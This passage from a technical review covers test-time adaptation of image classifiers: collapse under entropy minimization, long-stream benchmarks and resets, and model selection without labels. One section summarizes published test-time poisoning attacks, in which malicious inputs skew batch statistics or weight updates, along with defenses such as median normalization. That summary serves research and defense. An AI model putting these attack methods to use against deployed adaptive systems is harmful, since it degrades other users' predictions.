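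The check assumes that shape identifies the class and that the misleading clues survive shuffling. These assumptions suit birds and digits but may suit tissue less well, because the texture that distinguishes a tumor could also survive shuffling. DeYO also remained erratic on difficult streams. On foggy images arriving one at a time, a group-normalized ResNet-50 adapted with DeYO averaged 20.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points between runs, while the source-only model scored 33.6%.

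Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on images with severe zoom blur, adapting to one image at a time and changing only the random seed. Average entropy varied between 0.241 and 0.249 across the runs, while accuracy varied between 32.9% and 45.1%. The most accurate run had an entropy of 0.247. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have meant 34.6% accuracy, more than ten points below the best.

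To address this, they adapt several copies of the normalization parameters at once, push the copies to respond to different aspects of the input, and average the predictions. They report gains of 2 to 3% with single images. Averaging makes the result depend less on one unlucky run, but it multiplies the computation needed for adaptation and can't remove a bias that all the copies share.

### Balancing the predicted classes

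If collapse begins with an overpredicted class, limiting that class's influence is a direct fix. Nielen and colleagues divide each input's entropy loss by the number of classes times the recent share of predictions in its predicted class. If 85% of patches are predicted normal and the rest tumor, each patch predicted normal gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and each patch predicted tumor gets 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. The two groups then have equal total weight in the loss. When there are many classes, the method estimates the shares with a running average over batches. In their tests on four medical datasets and ImageNet-C, this weighting prevented collapse and did at least as well as the best earlier methods.

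The weighting is appropriate when the domain shift has caused the skew in predictions. If the classes really are unequal in frequency, it can amplify errors. Suppose 90% of patches are normal and the network misclassifies 5% of each class. It then labels 14% of patches as tumor, and about a third of those are normal. Giving the two predicted classes equal total weight raises the misclassified patches' share of the loss weight from 5% to 16%.

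For segmentation, Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues replace entropy altogether. They take the most confident 20% of pixels in each predicted class, treat their predictions as labels, and weight the two classes equally. They refresh these labels after every step and train only the text prompts. Unlike entropy, this loss still has a strong gradient when a confident prediction disagrees with its label. But the labels come from the model, so the method depends on most of the selected pixels in each class being labeled correctly.

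SHOT's diversity term, which rewards varied predictions over the whole target set, also helps prevent collapse. But Kang and Guo point out that it can't steer predictions away from a wrong class if corruption has made all the predictions in a batch identical. Combined with the entropy loss, the term measures how much the individual predictions differ from their average, which is zero for identical predictions whichever class they favor.

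Their method therefore adds a penalty for departing from a reference distribution over the classes. It estimates the reference from the first batches, before any update, using only the order of the class probabilities for each image, since their exact values would carry more of the bias. The reference then stays fixed, so the method assumes that the first batches represent the class frequencies of the rest of the stream, which would be false for a stream sorted by class. The method had the highest accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of seven image-text models and three sets of corrupted images.

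## What happens when adaptation runs on without end?

A deployed camera may process millions of images, many more than most tests have used. Without resets, an early mistake can affect all later predictions. Wang and colleagues ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C without a reset. On the first corruption, its error was 37.2%, compared with 42.1% for a network that only re-estimated its normalization statistics. On the last corruption, Tent's error was 90.4% and the other network's was 41.2%.

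### Error accumulation and forgetting

The decline comes from a feedback loop. A wrong pseudo-label changes the weights, and the changed weights produce more wrong pseudo-labels for the next batch. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* splits each update into two parts:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + dₜ + eₜ

Here dₜ is the step that the true labels would have produced, and eₜ is the error that wrong pseudo-labels add to it.

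A simplified model shows how fast such errors can compound. Let D be the distance that wrong labels have moved the weights so far. Each step adds 1 for mistakes that would happen anyway, and kD for mistakes that the earlier drift causes:

D_new = (1 + k) D + 1

With k = 0, D is 1,000 after 1,000 steps. With k = 0.01, D is 170 after 100 steps and about 2 million after 1,000. In a real network, the growth slows once nearly every prediction is certain, because the entropy gradient vanishes, but the network has usually collapsed by then. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls slow error accumulation "drift" and fast error accumulation "collapse".

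Forgetting, the loss of something the model could do before, is a separate problem from error accumulation, which lowers accuracy on the current data. A driving model could adapt correctly to months of snow, with no wrong labels, and still do worse than the original model once the snow melts.

In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured forgetting by adapting a network to corrupted images and then testing it on clean ones. Tent lowered accuracy on clean images even when they reset the network before each new corruption. Without resets, accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell quickly after the first three corruptions, eventually to zero.

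### Averaged teachers and random restoration

CoTTA, the method of Wang and colleagues, has a defense against each problem. It uses two copies of the network, a student that learns by gradient descent and a teacher that supplies the pseudo-labels and the final predictions. At every batch, it does the following:

1. Predict the labels with the teacher. If the source model is unsure about the input, average the teacher's predictions over 32 altered copies.
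2. Train the student to match these predictions.
3. Move the teacher slightly toward the student, typically by keeping 99.9% of the teacher's weights and adding 0.1% of the student's.
4. Return each of the student's weights to its source value with a probability of 1%.

The averaging in steps 1 and 3 makes the pseudo-labels more accurate. Step 4 limits forgetting by restoring each weight about once every 100 updates. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent had an error of 20.7%. The averaged teacher alone lowered it to 18.3%, adding the altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding random restoration lowered it to 16.2%.

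Wang and colleagues also tested CoTTA on street scenes that cycled through fog, night, rain and snow ten times. At night, the overlap between Tent's predicted regions and the true ones fell from 40.2% in the first round to 29.8% in the last, while CoTTA's stayed at about 41%. The source-only model, which does not adapt, scored 40.3%, so CoTTA was only slightly more accurate at night than no adaptation. CoTTA also needs a lot of memory and compute, because it stores three sets of weights and may run the teacher 32 extra times per input.

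On longer streams, the averaged teacher only delayed the errors. After n steps, the source weights make up only 0.999ⁿ of the teacher, or 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The rest comes from past versions of the student, including their errors. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tested CoTTA's loss with an averaged teacher but without restoration. Accuracy was 27.3% on one pass through ImageNet-C and 7.9% over 20 passes, while the source-only model scored 18.0%. With a teacher frozen at the source weights, accuracy was 28.8% on one pass and 31.3% over 20. A frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but the student's errors can't make its labels worse.

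Freezing the teacher makes adaptation slower and more limited. Complete CoTTA, with restoration, averaged 52.8% accuracy over the same 20 passes, but only 35.4% with its teacher frozen. On a longer stream without repeated passes, freezing the teacher raised CoTTA's accuracy from 8.3% to 26.3%. Whether freezing helps depends on the length of the stream, which a developer may not know.

### Filters and pulls toward the source

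EATA, by Niu and colleagues, minimizes entropy on fewer images. It skips images with high entropy, using the limit SAR later adopted, and gives more weight to the most confident of the rest. It also skips images whose predictions closely resemble the average of earlier predictions, since they would add little. On ImageNet-C this halved the number of images that needed a gradient, but the time to process 50,000 noisy images fell only from 113 to 102 seconds.

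Against forgetting, EATA adds a penalty to the loss:

β Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

θᵢ⁰ is the source value of parameter i, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The importance ωᵢ is the average squared gradient of the loss for that parameter, measured before adaptation on source-like images with pseudo-labels. If two parameters have importances of 10 and 0.1, moving the first by a given amount costs 100 times as much as moving the second. EATA kept accuracy on clean images close to its original level throughout the 15 corruptions. But a developer needs a few hundred unlabeled images that resemble the source data, and the penalty slows adaptation to new domains.

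ROID, a 2024 method by Marsden, Döbler and Yang, averages the adapted weights with the source weights after every update. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes this as a penalty on the squared distance from the source. The two descriptions are compatible, because a gradient step on such a penalty moves the weights a fixed fraction of the way back. If r is that fraction, the simplified model becomes

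D_new = (1 − r) ((1 + k) D + 1)

With k = 0.01, a pull of r = 0.02 holds D at about 96, but a pull of r = 0.005 is too weak to stop D from growing without limit. The pull shrinks useful changes at the same rate as errors, so with r = 0.02 only 13% of any update is left after 100 steps.

A fixed pull can also fail when the data get harder. If k rises from 0.01 to 0.02, D does not settle under a pull of 0.02 until it reaches 2,450. PeTTA, which Hoang, Vo and Do proposed in 2024, therefore strengthens the pull as the model moves away from the source, leaving it free to adapt near its starting point. In the simplified model, a pull of r = 0.0002 D holds D at about 99 when k is 0.01 and about 134 when k is 0.02. However, distance from the source is only a proxy for error, and a large shift in the data may require a large change in the model.

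PeTTA also slows its teacher's updates as the drift grows, keeps a class-balanced memory of recent inputs, and uses stored statistics of source features, which someone with access to the source data must supply. Reruns of PeTTA have produced different results. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) found that it beat the source-only model at all three difficulty levels of a long benchmark but scored well below ROID. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, it reached 13.4% on the same benchmark, below the source-only model's 16.8%.

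### A stream long enough to show the damage

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built that benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), because the usual test, the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in a row, was too short to show whether a method would last. The usual test also switches abruptly between corruptions, some much harder than others, which makes a slow decline difficult to see.

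Every CCC image has two corruptions. As one fades out, the other grows stronger, in severity steps of 0.25. Press and colleagues first measured how accurately an unadapted ResNet-50 classified images with each combination of corruptions and severities, which required 463 million corrupted images. They then chose paths from one corruption to the next that kept the model's accuracy near 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each level has nine runs, one for each combination of three corruption orders and three speeds of change. A run contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test.

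They also proposed a deliberately simple method, RDumb. It trains with EATA's filters but without the penalty, and returns all parameters to their source values every 1,000 steps. These are the accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Usual test | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
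| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without the penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

The usual test would have made CoTTA and the version of EATA without the penalty look safe. EATA itself stayed above the source-only model on ResNet-50, but on a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, below the source-only model's 42.0%. All seven earlier methods that trained parameters therefore fell below the source-only model in some setting, while re-estimating the batch statistics never did in the ResNet-50 tests. RDumb raised the transformer's accuracy to 50.2%, but it also fell below the source-only model in one case, scoring 8.0% against 9.3% with a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard.

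Frequent resets do little harm here because adaptation is fast. On held-out corruptions, accuracy without resets peaked after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy also varied little with the reset interval, at 46.0% for 500 steps, 46.7% for 1,000 and 46.4% for 2,000.

Press and colleagues also reproduced the decline with two Gaussian classes and a one-layer classifier that minimizes entropy. With moderate noise, the classifier found the direction that separates the classes and stayed there. With more noise at nearly a right angle to that direction, it first improved and then turned toward the noise, where it could make more confident predictions. Its weights kept growing. The weights of a real ResNet-50 also grew, but only after accuracy had collapsed, so limiting their size would come too late to prevent the collapse. Strengthening EATA's penalty didn't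 help the transformer either. Doubling it cut accuracy on CCC-Medium from 38.5% to 16.5%.

Small datasets can hide the problem, though the outcome depends on the setup. Tent did not collapse over 100 million CIFAR-10-C images in one test, but it scored only 20.1% over 20 passes in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no decline on a CIFAR-10-C stream, and Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned, but the stream had only 256 batches, about a quarter of the interval between RDumb's resets.

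### Resetting only when and where it seems necessary

A fixed interval takes no account of how the model is doing. Lim and colleagues replaced it with a score for how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes. They average the raw class scores over a batch, convert the averages into probabilities p(c), and compute

C = Σ p(c) log p(c)

This score is the negative entropy of the averaged prediction, so it rises toward 0 as predictions concentrate on one class. On CCC-Hard, its correlation with a collapsing model's accuracy was 0.88, with accuracy falling as concentration rose.

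The method compares each batch's score with a running average of earlier scores and resets the model when the new score is higher. After a reset, the average starts again from a high value, which gives the model time to adapt. A stream with imbalanced classes raises the running average along with the batch scores, so it doesn't trigger constant resets, though a sudden run of one class can still trigger one.

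The reset covers only part of the network, starting at the output, because earlier research found that wrong labels damage the last layers first. The share of layers to reset is

share = 0.5 + 20 × (C − running average)

for a ResNet-50, up to a maximum of 1. If the score exceeds the average by 0.01, the last 70% of the layers return to their source values. A penalty like EATA's then pulls important parameters toward their average adapted values from before the reset, so that some of the learning can return.

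Lim and colleagues added periodic resets and their own resets to ROID. The last two columns of the table come from a test that repeats four corruptions 20 times. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | First visit | 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 | 35.32 | 38.02 |
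| ROID, periodic resets | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 | 35.60 | 35.75 |
| ROID, adaptive and selective resets | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 | 35.66 | 42.96 |

The reported 44.12% improvement on CCC-Hard is a relative gain over periodic resets. Accuracy rises by 6.8 percentage points, from 15.41% to 22.21%, so the adapted model is still wrong on more than three quarters of the images. On the two easier levels, the gain over plain ROID is about two points.

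The timing of resets and the choice of layers to reset both contributed. On one set of CCC runs, the complete method averaged 38.3% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when it reset at fixed intervals and 35.4% when it reset every layer. The complete method took 0.200 seconds per batch, against 0.125 for ROID. Lim and colleagues chose its several settings on a small part of one CCC-Hard run and used the same values everywhere.

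*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reached the opposite conclusion for transformers. On CCC-Hard with a vision transformer, it measured ROID's accuracy at 24.0% without resets, 23.5% with periodic resets and 16.0% with adaptive and selective ones. Lim and colleagues had measured 14.3%, 25.7% and 28.1%. Run length may explain part of the difference. Lim and colleagues used 7.5 million images per run, while *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* used 50,000, which gives ROID little time to accumulate errors, so a reset has less damage to undo. ROID's accuracy also varied widely across the longer runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, as one would expect if it collapsed in only some of them.

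The first study attributes this to resets toward a source model that hardly works on such images. It proposes weakening the pull toward the source when the source model's predictions have high entropy. This is sensible, but it accounted for only about 0.04 of the 1.05 points by which the new method beat ROID with adaptive resets on a ResNet-50. Most of the rest came from other additions, especially averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image. The change also wouldn't weaken the pull toward a source model that is confidently wrong, because its predictions would have low entropy.

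### Does anything carry over between domains?

A full reset discards everything the model has learned since the last one. On CCC-Hard, Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average. The other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points on average, and the model then needed 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the interval between resets. With adaptive and selective resets, the share of harmful resets was almost the same, but those resets lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average and recovery took 32 batches.

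RDumb can hardly be said to learn across domains. The 1,000 steps between its resets cover 64,000 images, about as many as one transition between corruptions on CCC-Medium at the middle speed, so the model learns roughly one domain before it is reset and starts on the next. Even within an interval, adaptation adds less than the table seems to show. Averaged over the three CCC levels, RDumb beat the source-only model by 15 points, but new batch statistics alone accounted for about 8 of them. RDumb still did better than methods that kept their updates, so whatever those methods carried from one domain to the next helped them less than the accompanying errors hurt them.

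The test with four repeated corruptions suggests that some learning can be worth keeping. With adaptive and selective resets, accuracy rose by 7.3 points between the first and the 20th visit, while with periodic resets it hardly changed. But three of the four corruptions are types of noise, so what helps with one probably helps with the others. Some of the improvement may also come from training repeatedly on the same 5,000 images per corruption. When Lim and colleagues instead cycled through clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches, accuracy rose only from 46.1% to 46.3%.

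No reset schedule can fix the poor normalization statistics that come from very small batches. With four images per batch on part of CCC-Easy, adaptive and selective resets reached 25.6% accuracy and periodic resets 17.9%, both below the source-only model's roughly 34%. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) found that RDumb and SAR occasionally collapsed when images arrived one at a time. The paper's method uses the sensitivity of the entropy to decide both when to restore the model and which images to learn from.

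### Streams that mix several domains

Resets and repeated visits assume that the stream stays in one domain for a while. But a service that receives pictures from many cameras may get fog, noise and blur in the same batch. Niu and colleagues shuffled all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions together at the highest severity. EATA scored 26.6%, above the source-only model's 18.0%, while Tent collapsed. At medium severity, both methods beat the source-only model's 39.8%, with EATA at 52.6% and Tent at 41.5%.

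Even with correct labels, updates from different domains in such a stream would conflict. If foggy images need a larger scale in some channel and noisy images need a smaller one, an update that averages the two may suit neither. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues therefore give the normalization layers several sets of parameters, called experts, which can change in different directions. They tested it on mixtures of corrupted, artistic and adversarially chosen images, including one mixture with source images added to measure forgetting. MoETTA beat strong earlier methods in all three mixed settings. Separate experts remove the conflict between domains, but they still learn by minimizing entropy, so wrong predictions still feed back into the updates.

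## What can an attacker do by supplying the test data?

Long streams can damage an adapting model by accident, and an attacker can damage it on purpose. The model learns from every user's test inputs, so one user's images can change the answer another user gets. This can happen through the batch statistics, which all inputs in a batch share, or through weight updates, which persist into later batches.

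If a channel's values average 2 over a batch of 200 patches, with a standard deviation of 1, a tumor patch with a value of 3.5 normalizes to 1.5, well above average. If an attacker supplies ten of the 200 patches, each with a value of 42, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to about 8.8, so the tumor patch normalizes to −0.06. The patch itself is unchanged, but the later layers no longer receive the signal that set it apart. This distortion ends with the batch, while a harmful weight update lasts until other data or a reset undoes it. MEMO avoids both problems by adapting to one image at a time and then resetting.

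An ordinary adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a fixed model misclassifies it. Poisoning a model that adapts at test time can instead cause errors on inputs the attacker hasn't altered. Poisoning the training data can do this too, but the attacker has to get examples into the training set before deployment. With an adapting model, the attacker only needs to submit test inputs. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* that test-time poisoning is harder in other ways, because the model usually trains on each input only once, often changes few of its parameters, and keeps receiving ordinary inputs that can repair the damage.

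### What attackers know and control

Studies differ widely in how much access they assume the attacker has. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker, such as a malicious insider, who has the model's current weights and can see everyone else's inputs. Cong and colleagues assume an outsider who trains a substitute model on similar data. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker the weights from before adaptation, which are often public, but not the adapted ones. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) makes the same assumption but studies a more selective attack. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) assumes only that the attacker can submit images and read the model's answers.

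| Study | Attacker's knowledge of the model | Sees victims' inputs? | Inputs the attacker supplies | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current weights | Yes | Usually 2.5% to 20% of a batch | One chosen error, or general damage |
| Cong and colleagues | Adaptation method, and a substitute model | No | From ten images to 40 whole batches | General damage |
| Su and colleagues | Original weights, and answers to the attacker's own inputs | No | 50% of the stream, or 10% to 20% in further tests | General damage |
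| Nguyen and Nguyen | Original weights | No | Part of the victims' batch | A chosen label for every input with a certain pattern |
| Hoang and colleagues | Answers only | No | Unaltered images that the model got wrong | Collapse of at least one class |

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated personalization, in which many devices adapt a shared model to their own data.

### Attacks within one batch

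Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on images with medium corruption, in batches of 200. In each trial, they picked one victim image and a wrong label for it, then optimized the attacker's images so that the network would give the victim that label. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded.

| Test data | Attacker's images | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
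| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 25.9 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 55.5 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 80.8 | 75.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.5 | 98.7 |

When the goal was general damage, 20 malicious images per batch raised Tent's error on the other ImageNet-C images from 45.5% to 75.0%. An attacker can also make the attack harder to notice. On CIFAR-10-C, a version that tried to keep the other predictions correct still succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the other images by only about two percentage points. Even when the changes to the malicious images were almost invisible, 32 such images were enough for the attack to succeed nearly every time on ImageNet-C.

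Wu and colleagues designed the attack to distort only the batch statistics, ignoring the weight update, but it worked nearly as well on methods that also train parameters. Shared statistics therefore seem to be the main weakness when the attacker's and victim's inputs are in the same batch.

### Attacks that outlast the batch

Cong and colleagues studied the lasting damage by attacking four methods: test-time training with rotated images, Tent, DUA and RPL. DUA keeps a running average of the normalization statistics and uses no gradients. RPL trains the affine parameters on pseudo-labels with a loss that tolerates some mistakes. The attacks supply inputs that make the method's learning signal misleading. For test-time training, these are images whose rotation is hard to predict, and for Tent and RPL they are images for which the network's predictions are very uncertain. The attacker can construct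 these images with gradients from the substitute model, even if its architecture and training images differ from the target's. Random noise is enough to attack DUA.

Ten noisy images cut the accuracy of a network adapted with DUA from 76.2% to 41.8% on clean CIFAR-100 images. Fifty poisoned images reduced the accuracy of a network adapted with test-time training to 30.9% on blurred CIFAR-10 images, compared with 61.9% without adaptation. That network used group normalization, which doesn't depend on batch statistics, so the attack must have worked by changing the weights. Tent and RPL were more resistant. After 40 poisoned batches (8,000 images), Tent lost 12.5 points on foggy CIFAR-10 images and RPL lost 7.7.

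DUA's accuracy on ordinary blurred images recovered to about 66% after it processed 500 of them, whether it had first received 50 or 500 poisoned images. When the 500 poisoned images came after the 500 ordinary ones, accuracy ended at 44.4%. An attacker who wants lasting damage therefore has to keep submitting images, although a brief drop in the accuracy of a car's model could be enough to cause an accident.

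Hoang and colleagues' attack uses unaltered images and exploits methods that train on altered copies of each input, as many continual methods do. The attacker repeatedly submits images of one class that the model gets wrong, and the model trains on its wrong answers for those images and for the copies scattered around them. This moves the decision boundary further into the class, producing more errors for the attacker to reuse. In a simulation with two Gaussian classes, the model collapsed under this attack. Without the altered copies, the boundary moved but the model did not collapse completely. Hoang and colleagues note that ordinary users could cause the same failure unintentionally, presumably by retrying a photograph after a wrong answer.

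### How realistic are these attacks?

Su and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the danger, because a service that adapts on its own servers doesn't reveal its current weights and one customer normally can't see another's images. They also object to experiments in which all the poisoned inputs arrive before any ordinary ones, as in some of the tests by Cong and colleagues. In their own setup, the attacker starts with the original weights and keeps a substitute model up to date using the service's answers to the attacker's own inputs.

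They adapted the earlier attacks to these rules and added two new ones. One produces inputs that leave the model unsure between wrong classes. The other produces inputs that the model confidently misclassifies, which lets them pass entropy filters. The table gives the percentage error on other users' CIFAR-10-C images when half the stream is poisoned. The source-only model's error was 43.8%.

| Method | No attack | Attack of Wu and colleagues, adapted | Attack of Cong and colleagues, adapted | Unsure inputs | Confidently wrong inputs |
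|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

Without privileged information, the earlier attacks did little harm to most methods. CoTTA and ROID withstood all four attacks, and in most cases a poisoned model was still much better than one that never adapted. Su and colleagues conclude that the methods are more robust than people had believed.

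That conclusion fits CoTTA and ROID better than Tent. Tent's error rose from 20.7% to 39.2% with only 10% of the stream poisoned, and to 62.2% with 20% poisoned. On ImageNet-C, which is harder, an older attack also raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4% when the poisoned samples arrived in a concentrated burst. The rules are also lenient in some respects, since half the stream is a large share for one attacker, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range.

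Much of the disagreement comes from where the poisoned data is placed. Su and colleagues placed poisoned batches between ordinary ones, so other users' images mostly had their own batch statistics and the attack had to work through the model's weights. Wu and colleagues put the attacker's and victim's data in the same batch, which is also a valid setup but tests a different weakness.

The results of Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that sharing a batch matters more than knowing the current weights. Their attacker has only the original weights, can't see other users' inputs and doesn't know the adaptation method, but shares a batch with the victims. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen label to every input that carries a certain pattern, such as a patch stuck on an object, without changing its other predictions. To prepare for unknown batches, the attacker simulates many of them using their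 own images.

Across five methods, including Tent, EATA, SAR and DeYO, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of patterned images from CIFAR-10-C and 88% to 97% of those from ImageNet-C. Without the attacker's images in the batch, the pattern produced the chosen label less than 4% of the time. The mix of predicted classes hardly changed, so an operator who watches only for a sudden excess of one class would probably miss the attack. Unlike the attack of Wu and colleagues, this one requires the pattern to appear in the victims' inputs.

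The operator decides whether attackers and victims share a batch. An outsider has little opportunity to attack a hospital model that adapts only to the hospital's own slides, but far more opportunity to attack a public service that mixes its customers' images in every batch. Keeping customers in separate batches would protect the batch statistics, but harmful weight updates from one customer would still affect the next if they shared a model.

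### Replacing the mean with the median

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, changed the normalization layer so that a few extreme inputs can't move its center far. For the values z of one channel across a batch, the layer uses

η = median of z, and ρ² = mean of (z − η)²

in place of the ordinary mean and variance. If a batch contains the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. Changing the 5 to 105 moves the mean to 23 but leaves the median at 3.

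In general, a single value can move the mean by any amount, but an attacker who controls a minority of the batch can't move the median outside the range of the ordinary values. The median could exceed every ordinary value only if at least half the batch did, and those values would all have to be the attacker's. The same argument applies at the lower end. The attacker can still move the median within the range of the ordinary values.

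The spread ρ lacks this protection because it is still based on a mean. In the tumor example, if the other values follow a bell curve, the ten malicious patches would leave the median at about 2.07. The tumor patch would stay above the center, but ρ would be about 9, so the patch would normalize to 0.16 instead of 1.5. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which gave strong protection but substantially reduced accuracy, so they kept the mean for ρ.

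They used Wu and colleagues' attack to test the layer on batches of 200 severely corrupted images. The table shows the results, in percent, when the model only re-estimates its statistics.

| Test data | Attacker's share | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 83.9 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
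| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 91.8 | 2.8 | 40.1 | 40.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 97.8 | 0.4 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

The protection lowers accuracy by less than one point on the two smaller datasets and by about three points on ImageNet-C. It weakens as the attacker's share approaches half. With 40% malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, attacks succeeded 38.3% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary layer. When the attack aimed at general damage, the median kept the error on ImageNet-C at 69.7%, almost the same as without an attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the error still rose to 22.3%, versus 31.0% with the ordinary layer.

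Running averages of the statistics, like RoTTA's, also limit the effect of any one batch, though they adapt more slowly. A running average that gave the current batch a weight of 20% cut attack success on CIFAR-10-C to 18.2%, and combining it with the median cut attack success to 8.7%.

### Defenses against attackers who know about them

A defense such as an entropy filter may stop an existing attack but fail once attackers change their approach. Su and colleagues tested an entropy threshold in Tent-style training on CIFAR-10-C. It cut the error from 73.9% to 35.9% when the attacker used inputs with uncertain predictions, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% when the attacker used inputs with confident but wrong predictions. Park and colleagues saw the same problem with the attack of Wu and colleagues, whose malicious images tend to have low entropy. These images made up 20% of a batch before filtering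 and at least 15% of what remained.

Combining the threshold with altered copies of each image and an averaged teacher reduced the error to about 20% under both of Su and colleagues' attacks. Randomly restoring weights, as CoTTA does, didn't lower it further. But Su and colleagues hadn't designed either attack to defeat averaging. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack succeeded only 13% of the time against CoTTA, but this rose to 41% when they blurred, cropped and flipped the attacker's images while preparing them. They still hadn't optimized the attack against the averaged teacher, so a higher rate may be possible. Altered copies help against carefully tuned pixel changes, but Hoang and colleagues' attack depends on them.

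Some researchers have tried to defend the source model by training it on adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues tested such networks against an attacker who had their weights. On ImageNet-C, the attack's success rate with eight malicious images fell by about 80 percentage points, but with 32 it was still above 70%. When they also gave the source statistics 60% of the weight in each normalization layer, the success rate with 20 malicious images fell to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy. Cong and colleagues found that adversarial training stopped their attack on test-time training, but it lowered ordinary accuracy and made each pass over the training data take about 13 times as long. They had also trained the network on examples from their own attack, which makes the test easier for the defense. Compressing the images, reducing their color depth and resizing them at random all failed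 to stop the attack.

In Park and colleagues' main tests, the attacker already knew about the median. They added a version in which the attacker also tried to match the median of the malicious images to that of the other images. Against Tent with the new layer, this attack succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the original. Extra knowledge should not make an attacker weaker, so the added requirement probably hindered the attack, and the test doesn't show what a better attack could do.

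Nguyen and Nguyen's attack succeeded about 80% of the time against the median layer. They attribute this partly to gradient masking, in which a defense hides the information an attacker uses to improve an input but doesn't remove the weakness. A small change to a value affects the median only if that value is the middle one, so an attacker who works with the defended network gets little guidance. They instead prepared their images on the original network, which uses the mean rather than the median, and the images also worked on the defended one. This result shows that the low success rates in Park and colleagues' tests don't extend to every attack by a minority of the batch, although the 80% is not directly comparable with Park and colleagues' 19.2% because Nguyen and Nguyen's victims carry the attacker's pattern and the networks differ.

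## How can a method and its settings be chosen without target labels?

Every adaptation method has settings to choose. DANN needs a weight for its domain loss, Tent a step size, and RDumb an interval between resets. In ordinary machine learning, a developer tries several values and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out labeled data. In adaptation, that data would have to come from the target domain, which has no labels.

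Benchmarks include target labels, and most researchers have used them for tuning. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which had official code. The code for 30 of those 35 selected models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels, and the code for three more used target labels in some other way. Six of the papers named a label-free criterion in the text, but the code for five of them used target labels. Published scores therefore often show what a method can achieve with the best settings, which a developer without labels may not find.

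### How validators work and how they fail

A validator is a score for choosing between models without target labels. The simplest is source accuracy. In the counterexample from feature alignment, where the features match but the labels are reversed, a model with no source errors gets every target input wrong. More often, adaptation raises target accuracy but slightly lowers source accuracy, so this validator favors models that have hardly adapted.

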